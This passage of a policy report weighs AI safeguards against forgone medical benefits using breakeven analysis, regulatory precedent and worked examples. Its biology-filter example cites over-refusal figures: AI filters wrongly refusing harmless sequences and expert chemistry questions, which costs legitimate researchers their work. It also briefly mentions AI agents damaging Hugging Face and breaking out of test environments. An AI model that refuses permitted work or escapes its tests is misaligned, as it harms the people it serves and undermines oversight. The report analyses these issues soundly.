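Larger rules call for more analysis of uncertainty. For most major rules, an agency can describe the main uncertainties and recalculate the result with different assumptions. For rules that affect the economy by $1 billion a year or more, it should present a "formal quantitative analysis" that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. When the science is too uncertain for that, the agency may describe separate scenarios without estimating how likely each one is. It can also treat waiting for better evidence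 as one of the alternatives, and weigh what it would learn against the cost of the delay. The value of keeping a choice open in this way is called option value.

Agencies use breakeven analysis for effects that are probably important but that nobody can measure. The agency calculates how large the uncertain effect would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost, then judges whether the effect is likely to be that large. OMB wants the same calculation for unquantified costs, so an agency could also ask how many cures a safeguard would have to delay before it did more harm than good.

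### Driver's licenses and prisons

The Department of Homeland Security has relied on breakeven analysis because it can't estimate how many attacks a security measure will prevent. In 2007 it proposed national standards under the REAL ID Act for driver's licenses used to board planes. It estimated that the rule would cost about $23 billion over ten years, or $2.3 billion a year. It also estimated that an attack like the one on September 11, 2001 would cost about $64 billion immediately, or $375 billion including longer-run effects. The rule would therefore break even if it lowered the yearly probability of such an attack by 3.6 percentage points using the smaller estimate, or 0.61 points using the larger one.

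The department didn't show that better licenses could do this. To remove 3.6 percentage points of annual risk, the rule would have to stop every such attack in a world where they otherwise happened about once every 28 years. A reduction of 0.61 points is more plausible, but it still requires an attack about every 160 years that only a better license would prevent. The department later cut its cost estimate to about $10 billion, which lowered the risk reduction needed to justify the rule. It then delayed enforcement at airports until May 2025, so travelers waited 17 years for any protection the rule offered.

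John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, used the method to criticize the department in 2011. They calculated that the increase in homeland security spending since 2001 would be worthwhile only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the attempted 2010 Times Square car bombing, or more than four a day.

The Justice Department had better information when it wrote its 2012 rule against rape in prisons. The rule would cost about $470 million a year. Surveys of prisoners suggested that about 200,000 people were victims each year, and the department calculated that the rule would break even if it protected fewer than 1% of them. This analysis is much more convincing than the one for REAL ID because the department knew roughly how many victims there were and could compare prisons that had tried such measures with prisons that hadn't. For AI catastrophes,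 the information regulators have is closer to what the Department of Homeland Security had.

### Lost pleasure as a cost

Agencies have also estimated the value of what people give up. When the FDA required graphic warnings on cigarette packs in 2011, it estimated how much longer people would live if some of them smoked less. It then halved the value of these health gains, reasoning that people who stopped smoking would lose something they enjoyed. When it proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and cigars in 2014, it suggested that the deduction could be as high as 70%.

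A group of economists that included Frank Chaloupka and the Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling objected that most smokers start as teenagers, become addicted and later want to quit, so their spending on cigarettes is a poor guide to how much they would miss smoking. The FDA left the deduction out of its final rule in 2016, which also put no dollar value on the health benefits.

The FDA's deduction was probably much too large, but the agency was right to consider one. It had evidence to start from because people were already buying the product. A regulator would have no such evidence about a cure that a future AI model might find.

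### The dispute over cleaner air

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and PM2.5, the fine particles in soot and smoke. It announced the change in a rule on gas-burning turbines. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said the dollar values had implied more certainty than the evidence justified. It said it would still estimate how much pollution its rules would prevent while it looked for better techniques.

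Critics accused the EPA of valuing human life at zero. John Walke, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, told Random Lengths News (*When Lives Don't Count*, 2026) that the EPA had always acknowledged the uncertainty by publishing ranges. Seth Johnson of Earthjustice complained that the agency had given the public no chance to comment on the change.

The EPA's spokeswoman answered that not putting a dollar value on an effect is different from ignoring it. That is true in principle, and Circular A-4 depends on the distinction. But the benefits of cleaner air can be estimated in dollars. The EPA's study of the Clean Air Act from 1970 to 1990 put the benefits between $5.6 trillion and $49.4 trillion and the costs at $523 billion. Even the lowest benefit estimate is more than ten times the costs, so a wide range can still support a confident decision. The 2003 version of the circular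 also gives the EPA several ways to express its doubts without dropping the estimate.

In Mondaq's *There's No Such Thing As "Cost" Analysis Or "Benefit" Analysis*, a lawyer points out that any decision to regulate, or not to, implicitly puts a value on the benefits, so an agency may as well state that value. The change may still have less practical effect than the headlines suggested, because Congress told the EPA to base many air standards on factors other than how costs compare with the dollar value of health.

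Three months before the EPA's rule, under the same administration, OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* encouraged agencies to credit deregulation with gains in personal liberty even when nobody could quantify them. It also suggested that cheaper energy would increase AI innovation, which would benefit consumers. It told agencies not to rely on qualitative arguments where they could calculate. Still, an agency that followed both OIRA and the EPA would count an AI benefit nobody had measured while leaving out the value of lives, which researchers had spent decades estimating.

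### For and against breakeven analysis

Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defended breakeven analysis in a 2014 article on the limits of quantification. He argues that agencies often know something useful even when they can't produce an estimate. If a rule will cost $100 million and save at least ten lives each year, and each life is valued at $13.7 million, its benefits exceed its cost even if the exact number of lives saved is unknown. Agencies can also borrow figures from similar cases. When they have neither a minimum nor a comparison, Sunstein accepts that breakeven analysis can show only that the rule is justified if its benefits reach a certain size.

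I think that modest claim is sound for ordinary rules. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts one of Sunstein's examples and similarly argues that political appointees have to make the final judgment anyway, and that analysts can help them make it well.

Other critics say that unquantified effects get ignored. When OMB drafted the 2003 text, it warned agencies not to use such effects as "trump cards" where the measured benefits pointed strongly the other way. In *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the Center for Effective Government feared that agencies would have to show a net benefit in dollars before they could consider anything else. The final text partly addresses this concern because it calls for breakeven analysis and professional judgment.

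Opponents of regulation make the same complaint about costs. In *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, Crews (2023) argues that agencies ignore or fail to quantify the costs of most individual rules. Innovation that never happens is a good example, since it produces no expense for a company to report. He concludes that Congress should have to approve rules, because most of their costs can't be quantified. The costs of AI catastrophes are also hard to quantify, so by his reasoning a decision to leave AI unregulated would need congressional approval too.

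The opposite worry is that agencies can use unquantified effects to justify any rule. A federal appeals court made this objection in 1991 when it struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. The EPA had calculated the lives the ban would save up to the year 2000 and treated lives saved after that as an additional, unquantified benefit. The judges accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but rejected their use as "a trump card allowing the EPA to justify any cost calculus". They also faulted the agency for paying too little attention to the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos.

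### What analyses of AI rules have counted

Very few American analyses of AI rules exist, and none seems to have put a dollar figure on innovation lost to a safeguard. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies training very large models report regularly on their plans and safety tests. The department estimated the burden at about 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies. The estimate left out lost innovation, which was reasonable because a report doesn't stop anyone from training a model. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025.

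In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export control rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. When it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation, but its announcement contained no estimate of how much.

Executive Order 14192's requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one could affect future rules more than any estimate of benefits. Rules that concern national security are exempt, so an agency could regulate AI models on security grounds without repealing anything, but would need ten repeals to adopt the same safeguard as consumer protection. The order that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026 was addressed to one company, and Executive Order 12866 covers only rules of general application, so the government probably did not have to analyze what users would lose.

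California's formal requirements go further. State agencies must assess any rule with an economic impact above $50 million, including its effect on incentives for innovation. The state's privacy agency published an assessment in 2024 for rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions about people. It estimated that businesses would pay about $3.5 billion in the first year and discussed innovation without quantifying it. The agency later narrowed the rules, which reduced the estimated cost. California's 2025 law on frontier AI did not need such an assessment because the legislature passed it.

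### A breakeven calculation for an AI safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million Americans. To compare the cost with the benefit, regulators need a value of a statistical life, the sum they use to convert small reductions in many people's risk of death into money. The Department of Transportation uses $13.7 million for 2024. The EPA's figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million after inflation.

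At $13.7 million a life, the catastrophe would cost $13.7 trillion. The safeguard breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by

$10 billion / $13.7 trillion = 0.073 percentage points

or about one chance in 1,400. The EPA's figure gives 0.087 points. This is a cost of about $29 a year for each American, in exchange for lowering their risk of death by roughly one in 470,000. Regulators routinely value risks of that size, so the calculation doesn't stretch the value of a statistical life beyond its normal use.

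If the safeguard also delays medical advances that would have saved 1,000 lives a year, adjusted for the chance that the advances would never have come, it costs another $13.7 billion and must cut the yearly probability by more to be justified. The table shows the required cut with and without this loss.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Safeguard costs $10 billion | Safeguard also forgoes 1,000 expected lives a year |
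|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.73 points | 1.73 points |
| 1 million | 0.073 points | 0.173 points |
| 10 million | 0.0073 points | 0.0173 points |
| 340 million (everyone in the US) | 0.0002 points | 0.0005 points |

For the million-death catastrophe, each additional 1,000 expected lives forgone adds 0.1 percentage points to the break-even reduction in risk. This holds whatever value regulators put on a life, because the forgone benefits and the prevented deaths are both counted in lives. The forgone benefits add more to the break-even figure than the $10 billion cost does once they exceed about 730 expected lives a year.

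Whether a cut of 0.073 percentage points is plausible depends on the baseline. If the yearly probability of the catastrophe is 0.5%, the safeguard must reduce it by about 15%. If the probability is 0.05%, even a perfect safeguard would fail the test. A regulator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the baseline probability as well as the safeguard's effect on it.

In the last row, the required cut is about two in a million. Nobody could tell whether a safeguard achieves that, so almost any measure would pass. Enormous benefits from AI cause the same problem in reverse. If someone claims that the safeguard will delay by a year an AI that would save a million lives annually, a 0.073% chance that they are right is enough to make the expected loss equal the cost of the safeguard. Breakeven analysis works well for the first two rows, where people can argue about the required effect using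 evidence from tests and past incidents. When the claimed harms or benefits are much larger, the result depends almost entirely on whose estimate of the stakes is used.

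## Whether benefits and catastrophic risks should meet the same standard of evidence

Break-even analysis stops being useful if people can enter any stakes they like, so it needs a standard of evidence for the claims it includes. Critics of AI safeguards say that many people who dismiss a cure for most diseases as speculation take human extinction seriously on evidence that is no better. Some supporters of safeguards accept this and argue that claims about catastrophe should need less proof.

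### The case for a single standard

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes or for AI that cures most diseases. Jones invented the risks in his models, and Gan took his from forecasters' judgment. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he sees no basis for choosing among them. Nobody has a better basis for estimating the probability that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

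Anyone who discounts forecasts of benefits because earlier ones failed should treat forecasts of disaster the same way. The cheap electricity Strauss predicted never came, and neither did some of the catastrophes people feared. Sunstein notes that scholars once used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading examples of uncertain catastrophe, and that both examples now look badly out of date. Forecasters' interests matter on both sides too, since AI companies attract investors by promising cures and groups that campaign against AI risk attract donors by warning of disaster.

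The two sides also argue in much the same way. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. On existential risk, it found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The disagreement came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and much less from values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. The study covers only one podcast, and guests may not say everything they think. Still, if the dispute is mostly about forecasts and causes, it is reasonable to ask both sides for the same kinds of evidence.

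The same standard of evidence can produce different estimates for benefits and risks. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can do serious damage nobody asked them to do, and the zasocitinib trials are evidence that software can help design a better drug. Each supports an early step in a long chain of reasoning. It would be inconsistent to treat the attack as proof of coming extinction and the drug as irrelevant to coming cures, or the reverse.

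### Precaution that forbids everything

A lower standard of evidence for catastrophes resembles the precautionary principle, whose strong form requires people to prevent a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. A meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, endorsed this version in 1998 and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle gives no guidance, because regulation, inaction and everything in between create some risk. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid both a launch that might kill everyone and a pause during which patients might die for lack of a cure.

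Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. Most people feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size, so a new danger from AI worries them more than a missing cure. They also tend to think of nature as harmless, although disease is natural and kills most people. These habits would lead people to undercount forgone benefits. But the benefits may still be small, and people can easily overcount them when a company describes them vividly.

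The objection works against a rule applied to one risk at a time, but not against the weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The objection also leaves room to care more about some risks than others.

When people can list the possible outcomes of a choice but can't assign them probabilities, some philosophers would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Stephen Gardiner gives the example of two gambles, one that pays $100 or gets you shot and another that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, the second is the obvious choice, because it gives up only $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

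John Rawls thought the maximin rule made most sense when people had no reliable probabilities, faced an unacceptable outcome, and cared little about the gains they would give up. AI may meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third, since patients waiting for a cure care a great deal about getting it. Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternative and how much people lose by avoiding it. He warns regulators to consider the best cases too, which "may promise miracles". He still considers strong protection reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when delaying precautions would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

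On this approach, the evidence required depends on how much would be lost by acting. A biology filter with trusted access needs little evidence of danger, because approved researchers lose almost nothing. A ten-year pause needs much more, since hundreds of millions of people could die as a result if the forecasts of cures are right. Similarly, modest evidence that a model helps drug researchers is enough to loosen a filter for one vetted laboratory, but not to remove it for everyone.

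### Irreversible losses and the value of learning

Supporters of a lower standard of evidence for catastrophic risks usually point out that extinction is irreversible. Bostrom's side replies that death during a pause in AI development is just as final, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish the two losses.

A more precise argument concerns what people learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible decisions, such as whether to develop a wilderness. They showed that preserving it has extra value if people will later learn more about what it is worth. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a two-period example in which development brings a known gain in the first period and then either a further gain or a loss. If people will know which by the second period, they should wait whenever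 the first-period gain is smaller than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. A planner who averages the later gain and loss will develop too readily.

The same reasoning can apply to an AI model that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Suppose that a year of tests would reveal whether the model was dangerous, and that a safe model would prevent every death from the day of its launch. Launching now would kill 820 million people in expectation, a tenth of the world's population. If the launch waited for the tests, 62 million people would die during the year. On these assumptions, the tests are worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.76%. If they caught only half of the dangerous models, the threshold would be about 1.5%. If they caught none, the delay would lead to 62 million deaths without saving anyone.

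This calculation already accounts for Bostrom's objection, because it counts the people who die while waiting. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible decision can still be the right one. They also explain that a careful analysis already includes the value of learning, so it isn't a separate benefit to add. Bostrom's model with safety tests includes it, so a critic who added a bonus for keeping options open would count it twice. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too.

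A better reply for Bostrom's side is that waiting may teach people very little. Fisher and Hanemann concede that the case for development is stronger if people can learn its consequences only by developing. An oil company, for example, has to drill to find out how much oil lies under the seabed. Barnett similarly thinks that people make technologies safe by using them. But an oil company needs only a few exploratory wells, and an AI developer can study a finished model in a secure laboratory without releasing it. Bostrom's own advice to build quickly and then pause depends on this difference between building a model and releasing it.

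Economists who study AI disagree about how fast people should adopt it because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found in 2024 that people should adopt a transformative technology gradually while they learn about its dangers. Joshua Gans answered that if people discover the harms by using AI, faster adoption can be better, especially when adoption can be reversed. Reversibility is hard to ensure when the possible harm is a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

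Gan estimates what better information could be worth. The plan under which customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services has to allow for safety research being less productive than he assumes. If the regulator knew that his assumption was right, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss would begin with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers would lose 4.1%. Evidence about safety can therefore speed up the benefits as well as reduce the danger.

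But tests may be too weak to provide that evidence. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a few tests can hardly distinguish them. He also worries that people could repeatedly resolve to launch and then balk. There is always more to learn, so anyone who wants to wait for information should say what result would end the wait.

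### Who has to justify a risk

Supporters of safeguards also say that whoever imposes a risk on others has to justify it. The people put at risk haven't consented, but patients haven't agreed to a pause either, so lack of consent can't settle the matter. The burden of proof also determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If the developer has the burden, an untested model stays in the laboratory, but if the government has it, the company may release the model until someone shows that it is dangerous.

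It makes more sense for the developer to present its evidence first, since it has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them. American drug law already works this way. This approach causes the delays that Peltzman and Gieringer tried to measure, so Bostrom's side can fairly insist that the government justify the length of any wait. The same reasoning applies to claims about benefits. A company that cites future cures as a reason to avoid safeguards knows more about its models than anyone else, so it can reasonably be asked to show what they contribute to medicine.

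### What a forecast of cures implies about danger

People who expect AI to cure most diseases within ten years must also expect it to understand human biology much better than scientists do, plan years of research, and direct experiments with little help. A system with those abilities could probably also cause a catastrophe, by helping someone design a dangerous virus or by pursuing a harmful goal for a long time without supervision.

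Claims of catastrophe are also open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that capability alone doesn't lead to extinction. A system acting on its own would also need access to important systems and enough persistence to carry out a plan, and people would have to fail to stop it. For extinction, the damage would also have to spread everywhere, and people living in very different places would all have to fail to survive or adapt. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next, so they give no probability of extinction.

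Cures also require more than a capable AI. The AI has to do what its users want, the drugs have to pass their trials, and factories and hospitals have to deliver them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such an AI arrives within ten years. If it does, suppose it has a 50% chance of delivering the cures and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chances are then 15% for the cures and 3% for the catastrophe. Halving the chance that the AI arrives halves both, to 7.5% and 1.5%, so the cures remain five times as likely. Doubts about the timetable therefore don't favor either side. The comparison depends on evidence about how the AI would behave and how people would use it.

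Inferring from AI's dangers that it could cure most diseases is also weaker than the reverse inference, because a catastrophe might come from a less capable system. A person could misuse an AI that works exactly as intended, or many institutions could depend on the same faulty model. A catastrophe might also require only one failure that nobody contains, whereas curing most diseases requires many separate successes. Someone can therefore consistently take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still doubt that AI will cure most diseases.

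The argument doesn't apply to specialised tools such as AlphaFold. If such tools could cure most diseases, people could have the cures without most of the danger, but slowing down general models would then hardly delay the cures. Barnett avoids this difficulty because he thinks medicine needs general agents and accepts that their usefulness and danger go together.

### Why very large numbers mislead

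Even an honest estimate can be too high if people noticed it because it was high, as happens when a government funds the railway with the highest forecast. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The remedy is to move an estimate toward what is normal for similar cases, and to move it further when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose that new treatments of some kind save 10,000 lives a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. A company forecasts 100,000 lives for its own treatment, and forecasts like this have errors with a standard deviation of 30,000. If both follow the usual bell curve, the forecast deserves a weight of only one tenth, and the best estimate is

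10,000 + 0.1 × (100,000 − 10,000) = 19,000

With errors of 10,000 instead, the weight would be one half and the estimate 55,000.

The optimizer's curse affects estimates of risk as well as benefit. Someone who compares dozens of possible disasters and worries most about the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated it. Correcting for this is difficult with AI because nobody knows what average to move the estimates toward. A forecaster who thinks AI resembles earlier technologies will greatly lower the estimates of both its benefits and its catastrophic risks, while one who thinks it is unlike any of them will hardly lower either.

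Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff causes a different problem. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky that Bostrom retold in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if he simply multiplies the reward by its probability, and doesn't trust bigger promises proportionately less, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to get the wallet. Philosophers call a willingness to accept such deals fanaticism.

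Bostrom's 10^38 future lives can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile, even if the chance that it saves them is tiny. A tiny chance of nearly endless life can do the same for almost any AI launch. If both enter the same calculation, the answer depends on which probability is larger, and nobody can measure either. People can avoid this by ignoring probabilities below some level or by capping how much an outcome can count. Both remedies are somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who adopts one has to apply it to both benefits and risks.

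Many claims about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone alive would be a large risk by any ordinary measure, so comparing it to Pascal's mugging is no reason to dismiss it. A 5% chance of curing cancer would also matter a great deal. In both cases, the question is whether any evidence supports the 5% estimate.

### The 97% cut-off with uncertain life extension

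Bostrom's simplest model shows how much can depend on one assumption. It allows a 97% risk of death because everyone who survives the launch can expect to live 1,400 years. Suppose instead that this happens only with probability b, and that survivors otherwise live the 40 years they would have had without AI. Launching then raises life expectancy if the risk x satisfies

x < 1 − 40 / (40 + 1,360 × b)

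The same change affects how long to wait, because 40 + 1,360 × b replaces the 1,400 years in the formula for the launch threshold. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations. The last column assumes that the risk falls by 10% a year. It also keeps Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, which is too high, so the true thresholds would be lower.

| Probability b of the 1,400-year life | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never launching | Risk at which to stop waiting and launch |
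|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 19% |
| 50% | 94% | 19% |
| 5% | 63% | 13% |
| 1% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.7% |

Someone who thinks the long life is as likely as not (b = 50%) should accept almost the same risks as Bostrom. He can also argue that superintelligence, as he defines it, would greatly speed up medicine. But the results change a great deal when b falls to a few percent. No trial has shown that any treatment can keep people's death rate at the level of a 20-year-old's, so the evidence neither rules out nor establishes a b of 5% or even 1%.

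The lower rows still allow surprisingly large risks. At b = 1%, the model allows a one-in-four chance that everyone dies in exchange for a one-in-a-hundred chance of a very long life for those who survive. Few people would take that gamble, which suggests they don't value the fourteenth century of life as much as the first. When b is very small, the acceptable risk is about 34 times b. If someone thought the long life and the catastrophe each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, launching would still come out ahead in the model, only because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

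A longer promised life can also offset doubts about it. If b is 0.1% but the promised life is a million years, the acceptable risk returns to 96%. Lengthening the promised life requires no new evidence, just as the mugger needs none to name a larger reward.

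## Testing a benefit claim: two worked examples

Anyone can likewise make delay look worse by claiming that AI would save more lives. People who make such claims should therefore have to defend each number in the loss formula separately, and people who warn of catastrophe should have to defend the corresponding numbers in their own estimates.

| Factor | What a claim of benefit should state | What a claim of reduced risk should state |
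|---|---|---|
| V | Which benefit, and how many lives it would save a year | Which catastrophe, and how many people it would kill |
| p | How likely the benefit is by a given date, judging by similar promises | How likely the catastrophe is without the safeguard, judging by tests and past incidents |
| d | How much later the benefit would arrive | How long the protection would last |
| s | What share of the benefit the safeguard holds up | What share of the danger the safeguard removes, and who measured it |
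| u | What share nobody else would supply | What share of the danger others would not create anyway |
| Record | A published forecast that people can score | The same |

For a single drug entering trials, p can start at 6.7%, the share of such drugs that reach the market. A promise to cure most diseases has no such reference class, so the claimant should at least name the earlier promises that seem most similar and say how they turned out.

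A forecast needs a number, a date and a probability before people can score it. If someone gives fifty events a 10% chance each, about five should happen. A single forecast about curing most diseases can't be checked this way, so a company that makes one should also publish smaller forecasts, such as how many drugs designed with its general models will enter trials by the end of 2028. A group that warns of catastrophe could forecast how often AI agents will break out of their test environments next year.

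### A six-month delay by one developer

Suppose a leading company holds back a new general model for six months of safety work. A critic points out that about 62 million people die each year and concludes that the delay will cause half that many deaths, or 31 million.

This assumes that the model would prevent every death from the day of its release and that no other model could. Suppose instead that the model might eventually save 10 million people a year, about as many as die of cancer. Give it a 10% chance of doing so on schedule, which is generous for something much harder than a single successful drug. Suppose also that half of the benefit depends on the new model, because researchers could do the rest with existing ones, and that rivals would supply 80% of what the company withholds. The loss is then

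10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 50,000 lives

These inputs are illustrative, and each could be too high or too low. For example, a u of 0.2 means a rival releases a comparable model after about five weeks, but the gaps between leading American companies in 2026 suggest it could take two months, which raises u to a third. The table shows this change and some larger ones. Its last column gives the reduction in the probability of extinction that would save as many lives in expectation, from a world population of 8.2 billion, as the delay loses.

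| Inputs | Lives lost to the delay | Cut in extinction risk that balances them |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's figure | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| An optimist: V = 62 million, p = 0.5, s = 0.5, u = 1/3 | 2.6 million | 0.03 points |
| V, p, s and u all twice the illustrative values | 800,000 | 0.01 points |
| Illustrative values, but u = 1/3 | 83,000 | 0.001 points |
| Illustrative values | 50,000 | 0.0006 points |
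| V, p, s and u all half the illustrative values | 3,000 | 0.00004 points |

Even the optimist, who gives AI a 50% chance of preventing every death, estimates a loss only a twelfth as large as the critic's.

The lower figures don't prove that the delay is worthwhile. A cut of 0.0006 percentage points is about one chance in 164,000, which no test could detect, so the company has to show why the delay would lower the risk. In Bostrom's example, safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, or about 5% in six months. If the critic's figure were right, the delay would be worthwhile only if the model had at least a 7.4% chance of causing extinction. With the illustrative inputs, a chance of about 0.06% would be enough, even if rivals would create 80% of the same danger anyway. The optimist would need a chance of 1.8%, close to the 2% that Barnett supposes. So a person who shares Barnett's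 estimate of the danger, but thinks cures are less certain than the optimist does, should probably accept this delay, unless the company would spend the six months on something other than safety.

The result also depends on extinction being the danger. If the worst plausible outcome were an attack that killed a million people, the delay would have to cut its probability by five percentage points to make up for 50,000 lost lives, and no reduction could make up for 31 million.

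### A filter that refuses some biologists

In the second example, a company filters biology requests and wrongly refuses some legitimate ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well AI models screen biological sequences for hazards, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused to assess 6.6% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxins. The 6.6% figure can serve as an illustrative rate of wrongful refusals, though screening sequences isn't the same as designing drugs.

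Suppose that a year of drug research with the company's strongest model could eventually save 100,000 more lives than a year without it, and that there is a 20% chance of this. Researchers whose requests the filter refuses can use an older model that is two thirds as useful, so they lose a third of 6.6%, or 2.2%, of the benefit. Other companies' models make up half of that. For each year that the filter runs, the loss is

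100,000 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.022 × 0.5 = 220 lives

If trusted access lets approved researchers past the filter, and they send 90% of the legitimate requests, the loss falls to 22. If slow checks keep half the researchers out, it falls only to 110.

Trusted access matters much more when the filter is broad. Under the same assumptions, a filter as broad as the one on Fable, which covers nearly all drug research, would result in about 3,300 lives lost a year, or 330 if 90% of the work went through trusted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes its newest model for biology research as available to vetted organizations, but doesn't give the number with access.

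Suppose the filter is meant to prevent an attack with an engineered virus that would kill a million people, and that without any filter such an attack would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The narrow filter is then worthwhile if it stops at least 22% of these attacks, or 2.2% with trusted access. The broad filter would not be worthwhile even if it stopped all of them, but with trusted access it would be worthwhile if it stopped at least a third.

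The 6.6% may be too low for the researchers who matter most. An early version of Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, though larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. A single refusal can also end a long series of protein design steps run by an AI agent, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench*. If each project took 20 steps and the filter refused 6.6% of all steps at random, about three projects in four would stop, and the loss would be about 2,500 lives instead of 220. Refusals probably fall repeatedly on the same projects, so the true figure should be somewhere in between.

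### What a disproportion factor changes

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains its test of gross disproportion in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. Inspectors divide the cost of a precaution by its benefit, and a company may leave the precaution out only if the result exceeds the disproportion factor, which starts at 1 and rises with the danger. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely. Its example is a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure hundreds. Removing that risk over the plant's 25 years is worth £9,283, so with a factor of 10, the owner might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

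The usual factors go back to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still cites these figures. ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts have never set a factor, and HSE says it has no formula for one.

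If regulators applied these rules to AI as they stand, forgone cures would not count. HSE counts only costs to the company, not costs to the public. ONR also excludes sacrifices outside the company's operations, and says it has no authority to consider national needs such as "keeping the lights on". Suppose the six-month delay cost the developer $700 million. At $13.7 million a life, this equals about 51 lives, so with a factor of 10 the company would have to accept the delay if it were expected to save about five lives.

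Even the company's own loss might count for less than $700 million. When an oil platform stops for safety work, HSE counts little more than the interest on the late income, because the owner can sell the oil later. Some of an AI company's sales are also only delayed, though a model loses value as rivals catch up. Patients who die during a delay can't be helped later, which is a good reason to count their loss somewhere, even if a safety regulator's test is the wrong place.

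The next table therefore extends the test to patients. The first two rows show the required cut in the probability of extinction, and the others show the required cut in the yearly probability of an attack that kills a million people.

| Safeguard | Lives forgone | Required cut, ordinary test | Required cut, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay, critic's figure | 31 million | 0.38 points | 0.038 points |
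| Six-month delay, illustrative inputs | 50,000 | 0.0006 points | 0.00006 points |
| Narrow filter | 220 a year | 0.022 points | 0.0022 points |
| Narrow filter with trusted access | 22 a year | 0.0022 points | 0.0002 points |
| Broad filter | 3,300 a year | 0.33 points | 0.033 points |
| Broad filter with trusted access | 330 a year | 0.033 points | 0.0033 points |

The broad filter without trusted access is the measure most affected by a factor of 10. It fails the ordinary test even if it prevents every attack, but with the factor it passes if it prevents a third of them. For the delay, the choice of inputs matters far more than the choice of test, because the critic's figure is 620 times the illustrative one.

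HSE also expects companies to check how the result changes when they vary the inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a precaution that fails the test by less than that isn't clearly unreasonable. Plausible estimates of the losses from the six-month delay differ by much more than a factor of three, so a company would struggle to justify refusing the delay with this calculation. Both regulators add that a company can't rely on cost-benefit analysis alone, or use it to reject established good practice unless the alternative is at least as safe. If testing before release became established good practice in AI, developers would have little room to argue that it costs too much.

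### When the critic has the better case

A critic's argument is much stronger when the safeguard delays something that already works. Suppose a blanket rule on AI in medicine had kept a drug as good as the heart drug timolol from patients for seven months. By Gieringer's lower estimate, the delay would have caused about 4,000 deaths. That is far fewer than the 50,000 in the first example, but the estimate is based on a trial and a count of patients. A supporter of the rule couldn't lower it much by doubting p, s or u, since all three would be close to one.

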